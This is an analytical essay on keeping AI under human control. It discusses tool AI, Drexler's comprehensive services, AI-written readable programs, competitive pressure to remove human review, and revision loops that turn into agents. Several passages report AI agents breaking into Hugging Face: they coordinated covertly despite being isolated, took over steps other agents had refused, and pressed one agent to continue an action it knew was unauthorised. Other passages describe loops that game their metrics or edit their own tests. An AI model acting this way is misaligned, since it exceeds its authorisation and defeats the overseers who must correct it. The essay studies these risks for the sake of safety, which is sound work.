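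Engadget reports that some agents objected to certain steps on ethical grounds and that others then continued in their place. A break-in can continue despite refusals as long as another agent is willing to take over. But when critics review a program, a single critic that reports a fault is enough to defeat a plan to hide it. Drexler's argument depends on this difference.

He was also too optimistic in describing the protective conditions as easy to arrange. OpenAI had tried to arrange an important one by keeping its agents apart, but they kept finding one another. The company believes this habit spread from training in which it deliberately lets agents work together. Agents also took on goals from one another. When one paused after recognising that an action on outside systems was unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Critics that share a training history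 or any service with the author might do the same. The city would do better to run each critic briefly on its own machine, with a model from a different developer, and pass on only its report.

No one has tested whether very capable critics would stay honest in such an arrangement. The agents in July were cooperating to beat a test, and nobody had asked any of them to check another's work.

### What stays with the generator

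The table separates what people still have to worry about once the city installs its signal program.

| Risk | From the installed program | From the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A thief gets timing rules for traffic lights | A thief gets a system that can write almost any program |
| Misuse | It can only hold or change the lights | Anyone with access can order something harmful |
| Internal use | None, because it contains no capable model | The developer's own staff run it, sometimes with safeguards reduced |
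| Flawed output | Readers may find the fault, and any fault they miss repeats | It may write the same fault again, for this city or another |

The program takes the capable model out of daily use, but it doesn't always reduce how much the model runs. A city that consults an oracle every evening asks it 365 questions a year, so a search that tries 10,000 drafts of a signal program uses as many answers as about 27 years of nightly questions. The model gives all these answers during design, however, on machines where specialists can watch, and no answer takes effect until people choose to install it.

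Monitoring works only if somebody understands what it shows. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages on a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board. An alert on 19 July led to the discovery of the break-in, days after it happened. OpenAI also states in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI was running its most capable model with weaker protection than the models it sells. The program-writing strategy concentrates the generator's work inside the laboratory, so the strongest monitoring belongs there too.

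Reading the program protects the customer from the generator, but it doesn't stop the customer from using the program to harm others. Someone who orders software for breaking into other people's networks can receive a clear, well-organised program that does exactly what they asked. Drexler treats misuse as one of the main risks that remain in CAIS, since people can use AI services for good or harmful purposes. He hopes that advanced services will also help to detect and stop the people who abuse them.

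The model that writes the programs is no easier to protect from theft than any other capable model. OpenAI's response to the incident included quarantining the main model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and tightening access to the weights of others. A written program helps against theft only because customers need no connection to the model once they have the program. The program also keeps working if developers shut the model down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Anthropic temporarily paused some of its training. If a similar decision shut down the city's generator for a month, an office that relied on a tool or an oracle would get no new plans, while the signal program would keep running and only its next version would be delayed.

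Flawed output is the risk people can do most about, because they hold the program and can examine it for as long as they like. This becomes harder when many cities buy from one generator, though a single city wouldn't notice. If 50 cities order signal programs from the same model and it tends to leave out the case of a lone car on a side road, all 50 may install the same mistake. Each city's engineers would have to find it themselves unless the first to spot it told the others.

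## Competitive pressure toward agency

Reading a program, approving a timing plan and wiping an oracle's memory all take time or limit what the system can do, and a competitor may skip them. A delivery firm whose dispatchers approve every route has to compete with firms whose software sends out the vans automatically. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern expects such delays and limits to undermine any plan to keep AI as a tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that keeping people in a process slows it down and puts it at an economic disadvantage. He also makes the less obvious argument that freedom to act makes a system more intelligent.

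### The price of waiting for a person

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If p is the share of the original time that this part took, and s is the factor by which it speeds up, then the whole process speeds up by

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new time as a fraction of the old. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the rest shrinks from p to p/s. If a step takes a tenth of the total time, even making it instant speeds up the whole process by only about 11 percent.

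Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a person overseeing the software accounts for half the time each decision takes, then p is 0.5. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/0.5, or 2. The firm can therefore never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however fast the software becomes.

| How much faster the software gets | Overall speed with the person | Overall speed without the person | Gain from removing the person |
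|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 20 | 11 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 200 | 101 times |

Better software barely helps a firm that keeps a person in the loop, but it greatly raises the cost of doing so. Gwern concludes that a firm may eventually replace the person even with an AI that is worse in many ways, as long as it is faster or cheaper. He also doubts that a pilot who watches over an autopilot clearly adds to safety, because human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents. But accident figures leave out the accidents that pilots prevented, so they can't show whether such a pilot makes flying safer.

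He also thinks customers want results more than advice. A driver, for example, wants to arrive, and good directions are a substitute for that. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, which accounted for the later effects of each recommendation. One of the developers called the switch the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Nobody approved individual recommendations under either method, so the gain came from pursuing an objective over a longer period rather than from greater speed. That is closer to what worries AI safety researchers.

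Gwern argues that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model example of a tool, is part of an agent when Google runs it as a commercial product. He assumes that Google constantly tests variations on its users to increase use and advertising revenue. Drivers act on the directions, traffic changes, and Google collects the results. He calls the whole system a "secret agent", with an objective that its users can't see. Each route calculation still works as Karnofsky described, so the two descriptions are compatible.

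Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters, or the risk of someone hacking a whole fleet of drones could slow or stop the adoption of agents in particular fields, but he expects the competitive pressure to adopt them to remain.

### How choosing actions improves answers

Suppose the city's engineers want to know how many vehicles an hour a junction can take before it jams. They know the answer is between 0 and 1,000 and want it to within 10. A system that learns only from the traffic that happens to arrive might need about 100 well-spread observations. A system that can choose each test could try 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. After seven tests, the remaining range is less than 8 vehicles wide. Gwern cites a theoretical result for a simple problem of this kind, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from around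 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

He finds similar choices at every level of an AI system. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute, and when to consult a database or other software. During training, a system can pick the most useful examples, and it can also design the next network. A system without such choices depends on what its fixed data contain. Go programs trained only on human games can struggle with strategies so bad that no human in the data played them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

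Gwern's shortest argument is a proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool, so the best agent can always match the best tool and can beat it wherever acting helps. The proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploring. The first condition is demanding, as the July break-in showed when agents that already had the right answer carried on for days. The proof also compares the best possible systems, which a city can't buy, and leaves out the cost of running and checking them.

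Recent results partly support the second argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. But tools can benefit from this too, because a system can think for longer and still only display its answer. They also report that models keep improving when developers spend more computing power on initial training, in which a language model mostly learns to predict text that people have already written. This learning from fixed data has taken AI much further than the Go example would suggest.

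*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) compares scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in software projects. Systems that can open files, run tests and revise their work reached 78.4 percent by April 2026, while language models that only received retrieved material levelled off near 20 percent. Bhati attributes the difference mainly to the software around the model, but the agents also used newer models, so the two effects are hard to separate. OpenAI has since said that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability well, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. This makes the 78.4 percent unreliable, but it could have inflated both scores and probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Generators do this kind of software work, so Gwern's argument applies strongly to them.

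### Why Drexler expects people to keep the important decisions

Drexler argues that "AGI agents offer no compelling value", but he means only artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the form of a single system that improves itself and pursues broad goals, which is narrower than Gwern's agents. Businesses and armies want cars driven, theorems proved and opponents disarmed, and they care how well, reliably and cheaply these things are done. Comprehensive services would do all of them and would also coordinate other services. Drexler still expects curiosity and long-standing ambitions to attract some people to AGI agents.

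Part of this argument is true by definition. Drexler treats the "comprehensive" in his proposal as equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence, so an agent can't offer anything that the services lack. The practical question is whether many bounded services can match one flexible system at a similar price. Drexler answers that the flexible system would need the same abilities and coordination, and that putting them inside one opaque system only hides the complexity. Gwern quotes Bostrom's contrary argument in *Superintelligence* that writing special-purpose software for every useful task is infeasible, and that some tasks would change before anyone finished the software. Very fast automated development would weaken this objection for tasks that change every year, but much less for tasks that change during a telephone call.

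Drexler largely agrees with Gwern about speed in what Drexler calls tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading, where the side that refuses to let AI control the action may lose. He expects a different outcome for strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and less urgency, and where people may disagree about what counts as success. For these, quality matters more than speed, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades although it provides for an immediate response to an attack. People can deliberate slowly over a rule that machines later apply very quickly, as when the city council spends a month deciding how long pedestrians may wait and the signal program applies that limit every five seconds.

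Amdahl's law applies only to steps that hold up the rest of the process, and the council's deliberation holds up nothing, because the old program runs in the meantime. Drexler uses the same idea for AI research, where he distinguishes three roles for people. Participation means working inside the research loop, which can cause delays. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for signs of danger and stepping in. He places guidance and monitoring outside the loop, so neither has to slow it down, but both can still fall behind. If a system changes every day and people review it once a month, they see about one version in 30.

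Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, partly because giving it up brings more risk for less and less benefit. Under time pressure, he says, they could scan a menu of options and choose by gut feeling. That is fast enough, but it gives them only weak control if they can't tell whether the menu is complete and honestly presented. His argument shows that competition needn't remove people from strategic decisions, but not that those who remain will understand what they are choosing.

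### How the pressure falls on each proposal

Both of Gwern's arguments apply to tool AI, since a person has to act on every recommendation and the tool can't collect the data it lacks. An oracle may be at an even greater disadvantage. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads, so if 1 answer in 100 goes unread, it gets feedback on only 1 percent of its work. Resetting an oracle after each question also prevents it from learning from experience.

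The speed argument mostly does not apply to comprehensive AI services, because a service can act directly, as a self-driving car does. Development services can also choose their own experiments and pool the results from every copy in use. The main disadvantage of this proposal is that developers withhold information from each service for safety. An agent with access to everything might notice a useful connection that the city's forecaster, which receives only vehicle counts, would miss.

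The speed argument doesn't apply to the written program while it runs, because nobody approves its decisions one by one. The program may even be faster and cheaper than an agent. The city's signals need 3,456,000 decisions a day, and if each one required a call to a large model at an assumed price of a tenth of a cent, the calls would cost about $1.26 million a year. The program's few lines of arithmetic cost almost nothing to run. An agent could install the same program and replace it whenever conditions changed, which is Gwern's proof applied to this case. By using the program instead of an agent, the city therefore gives up only the ability to adapt between versions.

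His second argument applies at the design stage instead. The generator can choose which traffic to simulate, study the failures, consult other software and compute for days, as Codex did when it wrote its game players. The finished program contains what the generator learned but doesn't have the generator's freedom to act. Developers still have to decide how much freedom to give the generator, and the July incident is a reason for caution. If they confine it to returning text, they may get a worse program than a less careful developer would.

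Amdahl's law also applies at design time, when the time a person needs to read the program limits the speedup. Suppose writing and testing a signal program takes 100 hours, including 2.5 hours of reading. If a better generator does the other 97.5 hours of work 100 times faster, the total falls to about 3.5 hours, and reading takes up more than 70 percent of it. Bhati makes the same point about ordinary software, where an agent may produce ten plausible changes an hour and human review sets the pace. Developers will then be tempted to skip reading, the one step that the safety of the whole strategy depends on. They face that temptation only once per version, though, and the lights keep working during a delay.

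Readable programs cannot do some work well, because it involves perception or free conversation, or changes faster than anyone can rewrite and check the code. How much this matters depends on the time available.

| Kind of work | Example | Can people approve each step in time? | Could a readable program do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with clear measurements | Timing signals, assigning jobs to machines | No | Probably |
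| Slow, with clear measurements | Planning next year's bus timetable | Yes | Probably |
| Slow and open-ended | Preparing a request for insurance approval | Yes | Probably not |
| Fast and open-ended | Answering the telephone, driving through roadworks | No | Probably not |

Tool AI can handle the insurance request because someone has time to read it before sending it. During a telephone call, people can't approve each sentence, and they can't write every suitable reply beforehand. Buyers therefore have the strongest reason to choose an agent for telephone calls, where a written program helps least.

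### What companies adopted in 2025 and 2026

Most of the agents companies were using by late 2025 did slow, open-ended work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 systems that were in use or on trial. Two thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time, including teams building voice agents, whose main difficulty was delay. In 68 percent of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams deliberately gave up some capability for control because their hardest problem was getting agents to behave correctly every time.

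Interviewed teams reported that agents taking minutes per task were still ten times as fast as people. If a form takes a person an hour and an agent six minutes, and someone then spends six minutes checking it, the whole job takes 12 minutes. Checking halves the speedup, but the form still gets done five times as fast, which may be all the company needs. Both sides can claim support from these results. Among practitioners who had compared agents with other software or with people doing the work, 83 percent preferred agents, as Gwern would predict. But everyone surveyed was building agents, so the survey was unlikely to include companies that had tried agents and given them up.

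In a broader survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in May and June. Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were expanding their use of agents beyond trials, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share of smaller companies doing so stayed at 22 percent. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. If agents gave an advantage as large as the trading example implies, some of it ought to show in profits. But companies may need more time to reorganise their work, and competition could pass the gains to customers, which the survey wouldn't detect.

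About 6 percent of respondents credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and with significant value. Their companies were 2.7 times as likely as others to be expanding agents other than coding agents, and were also more likely to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output. This combination fits Drexler's view better than a straight race to remove people. However, the group has only 92 respondents, and successful companies may simply be better managed.

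McKinsey counts a system as an agent if it acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps by itself. That definition includes an assistant that files one insurance form and stops, so the 40 percent figure doesn't measure how many companies use AI with persistent goals.

Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Those organisations are using agents at design time to produce software, much as the program-writing strategy proposes. The survey didn't ask whether anyone read the code, or whether the finished software calls a model while it runs. Cost may also favour the strategy, since one in five respondents said that operating costs, including charges for using models, had limited their use of AI, and ordinary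 code avoids those charges once it is finished.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Coding agents offer the clearest evidence that people are giving up step-by-step approval. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic also studied millions of interactions with its models, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from that study that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without any approvals about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

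Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, especially during complex tasks. Gwern would expect the rise in autonomy, but experienced users kept paying attention. In Drexler's terms, they moved from participation to monitoring. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

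*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an agent wears down the abilities a supervisor needs, much as Gwern feared for people who rely on tools. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Some of this evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation and from people's own reports, so the size of the effect for agents is uncertain. The paper recommends deliberate pauses in the agent's work and rotating supervisors. Both would slow the work, and Amdahl's law shows how much speed a firm could gain by skipping them.

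They also note that nobody can list everything an agent might do, because developers build agents to be flexible. People can't check the telephone agent before installing it, as they can the signal program, so its owner has to either watch it work or not use it.

Developers of the most capable models held back somewhat after the July break-in. Anthropic's training pause and OpenAI's tighter controls on model weights show that a serious incident can outweigh competition for a while, at least among a few laboratories that were directly involved or had similar problems. But both steps concern how laboratories train and guard their models, and a bank that uses an agent to fill in forms faces different risks and rivals. McKinsey finished its survey on 8 June, a month before the break-in, so the results can't show whether the news made ordinary companies more cautious.

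## When repeated rewriting turns limited programs into an agent

A city that runs its traffic signals with an AI-written program can get most of an agent's ability to adapt by having the AI rewrite the program more often. Each new version is as limited as the last, but the AI and the program together start to behave like an agent.

### The revision loop

Suppose a shopping centre opens and last spring's timing rules leave long queues beside it. The engineers send the queue records to the generator, which writes a new version, and the city installs it. This revision loop responds to failures on the city's streets and can continue for as long as the city uses the program.

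*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop for the rules that manage computer systems. Its prototype, PolicySmith, writes rules for jobs such as choosing what a web cache should delete when it is full. A person supplies a template, a checker that rejects forbidden code, and a test that scores each candidate. In one search, a small language model wrote 25 candidates in each of 20 rounds. The best of the 500 did at least as well as 14 standard rules on the recording of real traffic used in the search. It beat all 14 on 48 percent of the other recordings from the same collection, so a good rule for one set of conditions is often not the best for another.

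Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that monitoring software could automatically start a search for a better rule when conditions drift. The old rule would keep running, with worse results, until the new one was ready, and a library of rules would build up. The researchers haven't built the trigger, and they want people to keep deciding the goal and the constraints. But they expect the intelligence in such systems to lie in "the process by which policies are generated", and someone who reads the current rule learns little about that process.

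### The program and everything around it

Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* describes the whole system more clearly. The program that plays Breakout is only one part of what he calls a heuristic system. The other parts are code that reads the game's state, records of past trials, tests and replays, a memory of what failed and why, and a coding agent that edits all of this. A single rule isn't a heuristic system, because the feedback and history have to feed into the next update.

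The coding agent can change the tests and the memory as well as the program, and it records the result of each round. In ordinary software work, a person comments on each round. Weng expects people to intervene less as models improve, and he thinks the loop can start to run without people where a system has clear boundaries. He also warns that a new rule can break an old ability, a misleading note can keep steering the coding agent in the wrong direction, and the program can end up exploiting a test that is too narrow.

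For the traffic signals, let v be the installed version, m the stored notes, d the queue records since the last revision, and J the objective, such as a low average wait. Each pass through the loop is then

(v′, m′) = G(v, m, d, J)

where G is the generator and v′ and m′ are the new version and the new notes. The program v only turns the present queues into a choice of light. It may contain neither J nor any record of last week. The loop as a whole has both. It takes in observations through d, keeps them in m, and acts on the city by installing v′, whose effects appear in the next d. The loop is therefore an agent, and J is its persistent goal.

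This can happen even if the generator has no lasting goal or memory. The engineers could delete the running copy after every revision, as they did with the sealed oracle, but the next copy would read the notes and continue the same work.

### One revision a year or one an hour

In the slow version of the loop, the engineers give the generator a year of traffic counts each January. They spend 2.5 hours reading the 500 lines it returns, test them in the simulator and install them. In the fast version, monitoring software sends the generator the past hour's records and the notes every hour. The new program goes live after automatic tests, without anyone reading it.

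The fast loop installs 8,760 versions a year. Reading each one in full would take 21,900 hours, the work of about 11 full-time engineers. If each revision changed 20 lines, reading only the changes would take an engineer six minutes per version, or 876 hours over the year, less than half of one full-time job. But an engineer who reads only those lines may think them harmless when the reason for them is in the notes.

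Suppose 900 cars an hour use the main road at a junction and 100 use a side street. The generator tests a shorter green light for the side street in a simulator that assumes the same drivers keep coming, and the average wait gets longer. Then roadworks force the shorter green for three weeks, and 60 of the 100 drivers switch to a residential street that has no detectors.

| Situation | Main road | Side street | Average wait the detectors record |
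|---|---|---|---|
| Usual green | 900 cars, 20 seconds | 100 cars, 60 seconds | 24.0 seconds |
| Shorter green, same drivers | 900 cars, 18 seconds | 100 cars, 90 seconds | 25.2 seconds |
| Shorter green, after drivers leave | 900 cars, 18 seconds | 40 cars, 90 seconds | 21.1 seconds |

The notes now record that keeping a green short for three weeks cut the average by almost three seconds. A generator that reads them may shorten the green at every similar junction and leave it short until drivers give up on those routes. The city would then be pushing traffic into residential streets, although no version of the program contained a rule about it. An engineer reading the changes would see only that a number in one line had gone from 20 to 12.

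A yearly revision could make the same mistake, since the year's data would include the roadworks. But the engineers would see all the shorter green lights at once, have time to ask where the drivers had gone, and could reject the change. Without notes, the hourly loop would probably not arrive at the trick, because the score gets worse in the first hour and the next version would undo the change.

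### Why the pressure falls on review

Amdahl's law applies to the rewriting loop as it does to writing a single version. If the generator takes one hour to write a version and the engineers take eight to read, simulate and approve it, instant generation would shorten the cycle only from nine hours to eight, while halving the review time would shorten it to five.

A software company has already run into this limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. Productivity was measured as the number of merged pull requests (changes that became part of the company's software) per engineer per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

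The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The announcement had little effect. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI tools and kept rising as they used them more. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI use was linked to about 1.46 times as much output, though this is somewhat uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily. The pull requests also got larger, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting up their work.

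The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each human reviewer had about twice as many. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

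Throughout, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but the typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while they kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, which suggests they had limited attention to give.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to open bug fixes than new features after merging AI-written code. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. They would also miss the shorter green lights on the side streets, because no engineer would have a reason to undo them while the average wait was falling. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may see smaller changes.

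Reviewers' attention has declined similarly in public projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source software from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for the others. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without such signs, but they had more to read, because the median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code. Comments are a rough measure of attention, and the study couldn't detect all AI use, so some pull requests without signs of it were probably AI-written too.

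Reviewers also use AI to help them read code, and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggested that the growing volume may have pushed teams to adopt it. In the same paper, 79 percent of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 89 percent checked whether the AI's comments were valid. But an engineer who approves a signal program after reading an AI's explanation of it is again relying on a summary, as users of a tool AI do.

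### Whether a collection of services is an agent

In 2019, before anyone had built a heuristic system like Weng's, people argued over whether the many limited AI services Drexler described could add up to an agent. Drexler held that a system of these services is not equivalent to a single agent maximizing a utility function. A theorem shows that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximizes a utility function, but the theorem doesn't extend to groups, even if every member's preferences are consistent.

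Suppose three services vote on timing plans X, Y and Z for the city. From best to worst, the bus service ranks them X, Y, Z, the pedestrian service ranks them Y, Z, X, and the freight service ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three services prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No score could put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so the group has no utility function.

This protects people only while the services have different goals. In the city's revision loop, one generator writes every version to improve one number, and nothing in the loop counteracts this. Drexler claims that a group need not act as a single maximizer, but this leaves open that a particular group might. He acknowledges in a heading of his report that the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors call for further study".

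Drexler also expected instrumental goals to arise in systems of services as tropisms, tendencies like a plant's growth toward light. A revision loop might well develop one. Versions that record more data give the generator more to work with, so later versions may record more and more, and the engineers may end up buying extra detectors that nobody planned for. Drexler distinguishes a system with such tendencies from an agent with a will. The distinction matters for predicting whether the system would resist being switched off, but the city would have the extra detectors in either case.

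*Comments on CAIS*, which the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published in January 2019 after several conversations with Drexler, argues that a system of services would be much more like an agent than Drexler claimed. Like Gwern, Ngo expected companies to remove people from the loop to move faster. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep one. The separate services would then merge into one system that decides and acts, perhaps with an open-ended instruction to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

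Ngo also argued that the service combining the others would need a broad understanding of the world to carry out and monitor complex plans, and would have to take on tasks of almost unlimited length. If this service had a goal, it could use all the others to pursue it. He guessed that Drexler would build it out of bounded services too, and that their real disagreement was about whether such a version could compete.

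The generator in the fast revision loop is close to Ngo's overseer, since it decides what the city installs, sees the results and tries again. Each call is short, as Drexler would want, but the notes passed between calls join them into one long task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a partial example, since they used a shared message board to combine their separate tests into one attack.

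Ngo nevertheless thought that superintelligent systems made of services were significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than unified agents that maximize without limit. He mainly doubted that the service-based systems would last, because he expected unified agents to overtake them eventually.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a summary of Drexler's report, agreed with the critics that unified agents seem to work better, since training a whole system together tends to improve its performance. But he saw a real difference between a trained agent and a set of services that someone has connected. He imagined one service that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another that carries out the next step. Each is bounded, and at first he thought the pair wouldn't have instrumental goals. A commenter asked what would stop the first service from writing a plan to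 cure cancer that involved deceiving people who might interfere. Shah conceded the point and said the instrumental goals would then belong to the plan, one level up from the services. He felt this would be easier to deal with, though he couldn't fully explain why.

The traffic example suggests a reason. The city's loop keeps its long-term strategy in notes and program versions that engineers can open and search, whereas a trained agent's strategy lies in weights that nobody can read. The idea of driving cars off the side streets would probably appear in the notes as a sentence about short green lights and falling waiting times. The notes help only if somebody reads them, and the generator that writes them determines what they include.

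The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, found much of Drexler's picture persuasive but doubted that agency and thought would stay separate. Much like Gwern, he thought AI systems that can choose where to direct their attention might at some point outperform those that can't. He reasoned that people will feel pressure to build an agent if it is more effective than a set of services, and he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. He reached no firm conclusion.

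Part of Alexander's account has not held up well. He took from the report that people would still have to apply what AI research services discovered, and that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. Bodkin and colleagues report that by August 2026, Anthropic said its Claude models led 26 percent of its research and development work, with people supervising and approving the results. They also quote OpenAI's Daniel Selsam as saying that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Drexler was right that AI can speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself, but he also pictured people guiding and monitoring the work, and those people may be approving things they haven't read.

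### What makes the loop more or less like an agent

A city that uses a revision loop can revise its program weekly or daily instead of hourly or yearly. Reading every version of the 500-line program would take 130 hours a year for weekly revisions and about 910 for daily ones, so one engineer could read a new version every day, but reading them all becomes expensive with hourly revisions. The interval also sets how quickly the loop can learn from its own effects. Drivers take weeks to change their routes, so over a year an hourly loop can repeatedly test, keep and spread a trick that depends on their habits, while a yearly loop gets one attempt.

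The choice of objective matters however fast the program is rewritten. PolicySmith leaves the scoring test to a person, but Weng's coding agent may edit the tests as well as the program, so a heuristic system could improve its results by making its tests easier. The city should keep the scoring formula, the simulator and the limits where the generator can't change them, and the council should decide what the formula scores. If the formula had included the residential street, the shorter green would have lost its advantage, though the council would have had to pay for detectors there.

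Memory turns a series of short tasks into a long one. The city could give the generator only the current program and the last month's counts, but the generator would then have to rediscover most lessons, good and bad. Or the city could keep full notes and accept that the loop will pursue strategies lasting months. Weng recommends that a coding agent regularly compress its history to keep the system maintainable, but a compressed history may omit the evidence an engineer would need to spot the side-street trick. Keeping the original records costs little and lets the engineers check the notes against them.

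The approval step determines whether a person ever has to understand what the loop is doing. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, development stops until they can. Auditors need few samples to find a widespread problem. If the responsible people would fail on a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one failure (0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01). But 17 audits spread over the hourly loop's 8,760 versions would have only a 0.2 percent chance of including one particular harmful version. Nobody has yet tried these audits.

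The city could also let the loop install some changes by itself, such as new green times between 10 and 60 seconds, and require an engineer to read any change to the rules. The generator then couldn't add a memory file or a network connection unnoticed, and engineers would have to read only a few versions a month. This wouldn't stop the side-street trick, because cutting a green time from 20 seconds to 12 stays within the limits. To catch that, an engineer would have to compare this month's green times with last year's and ask why those for the side streets had fallen so much.
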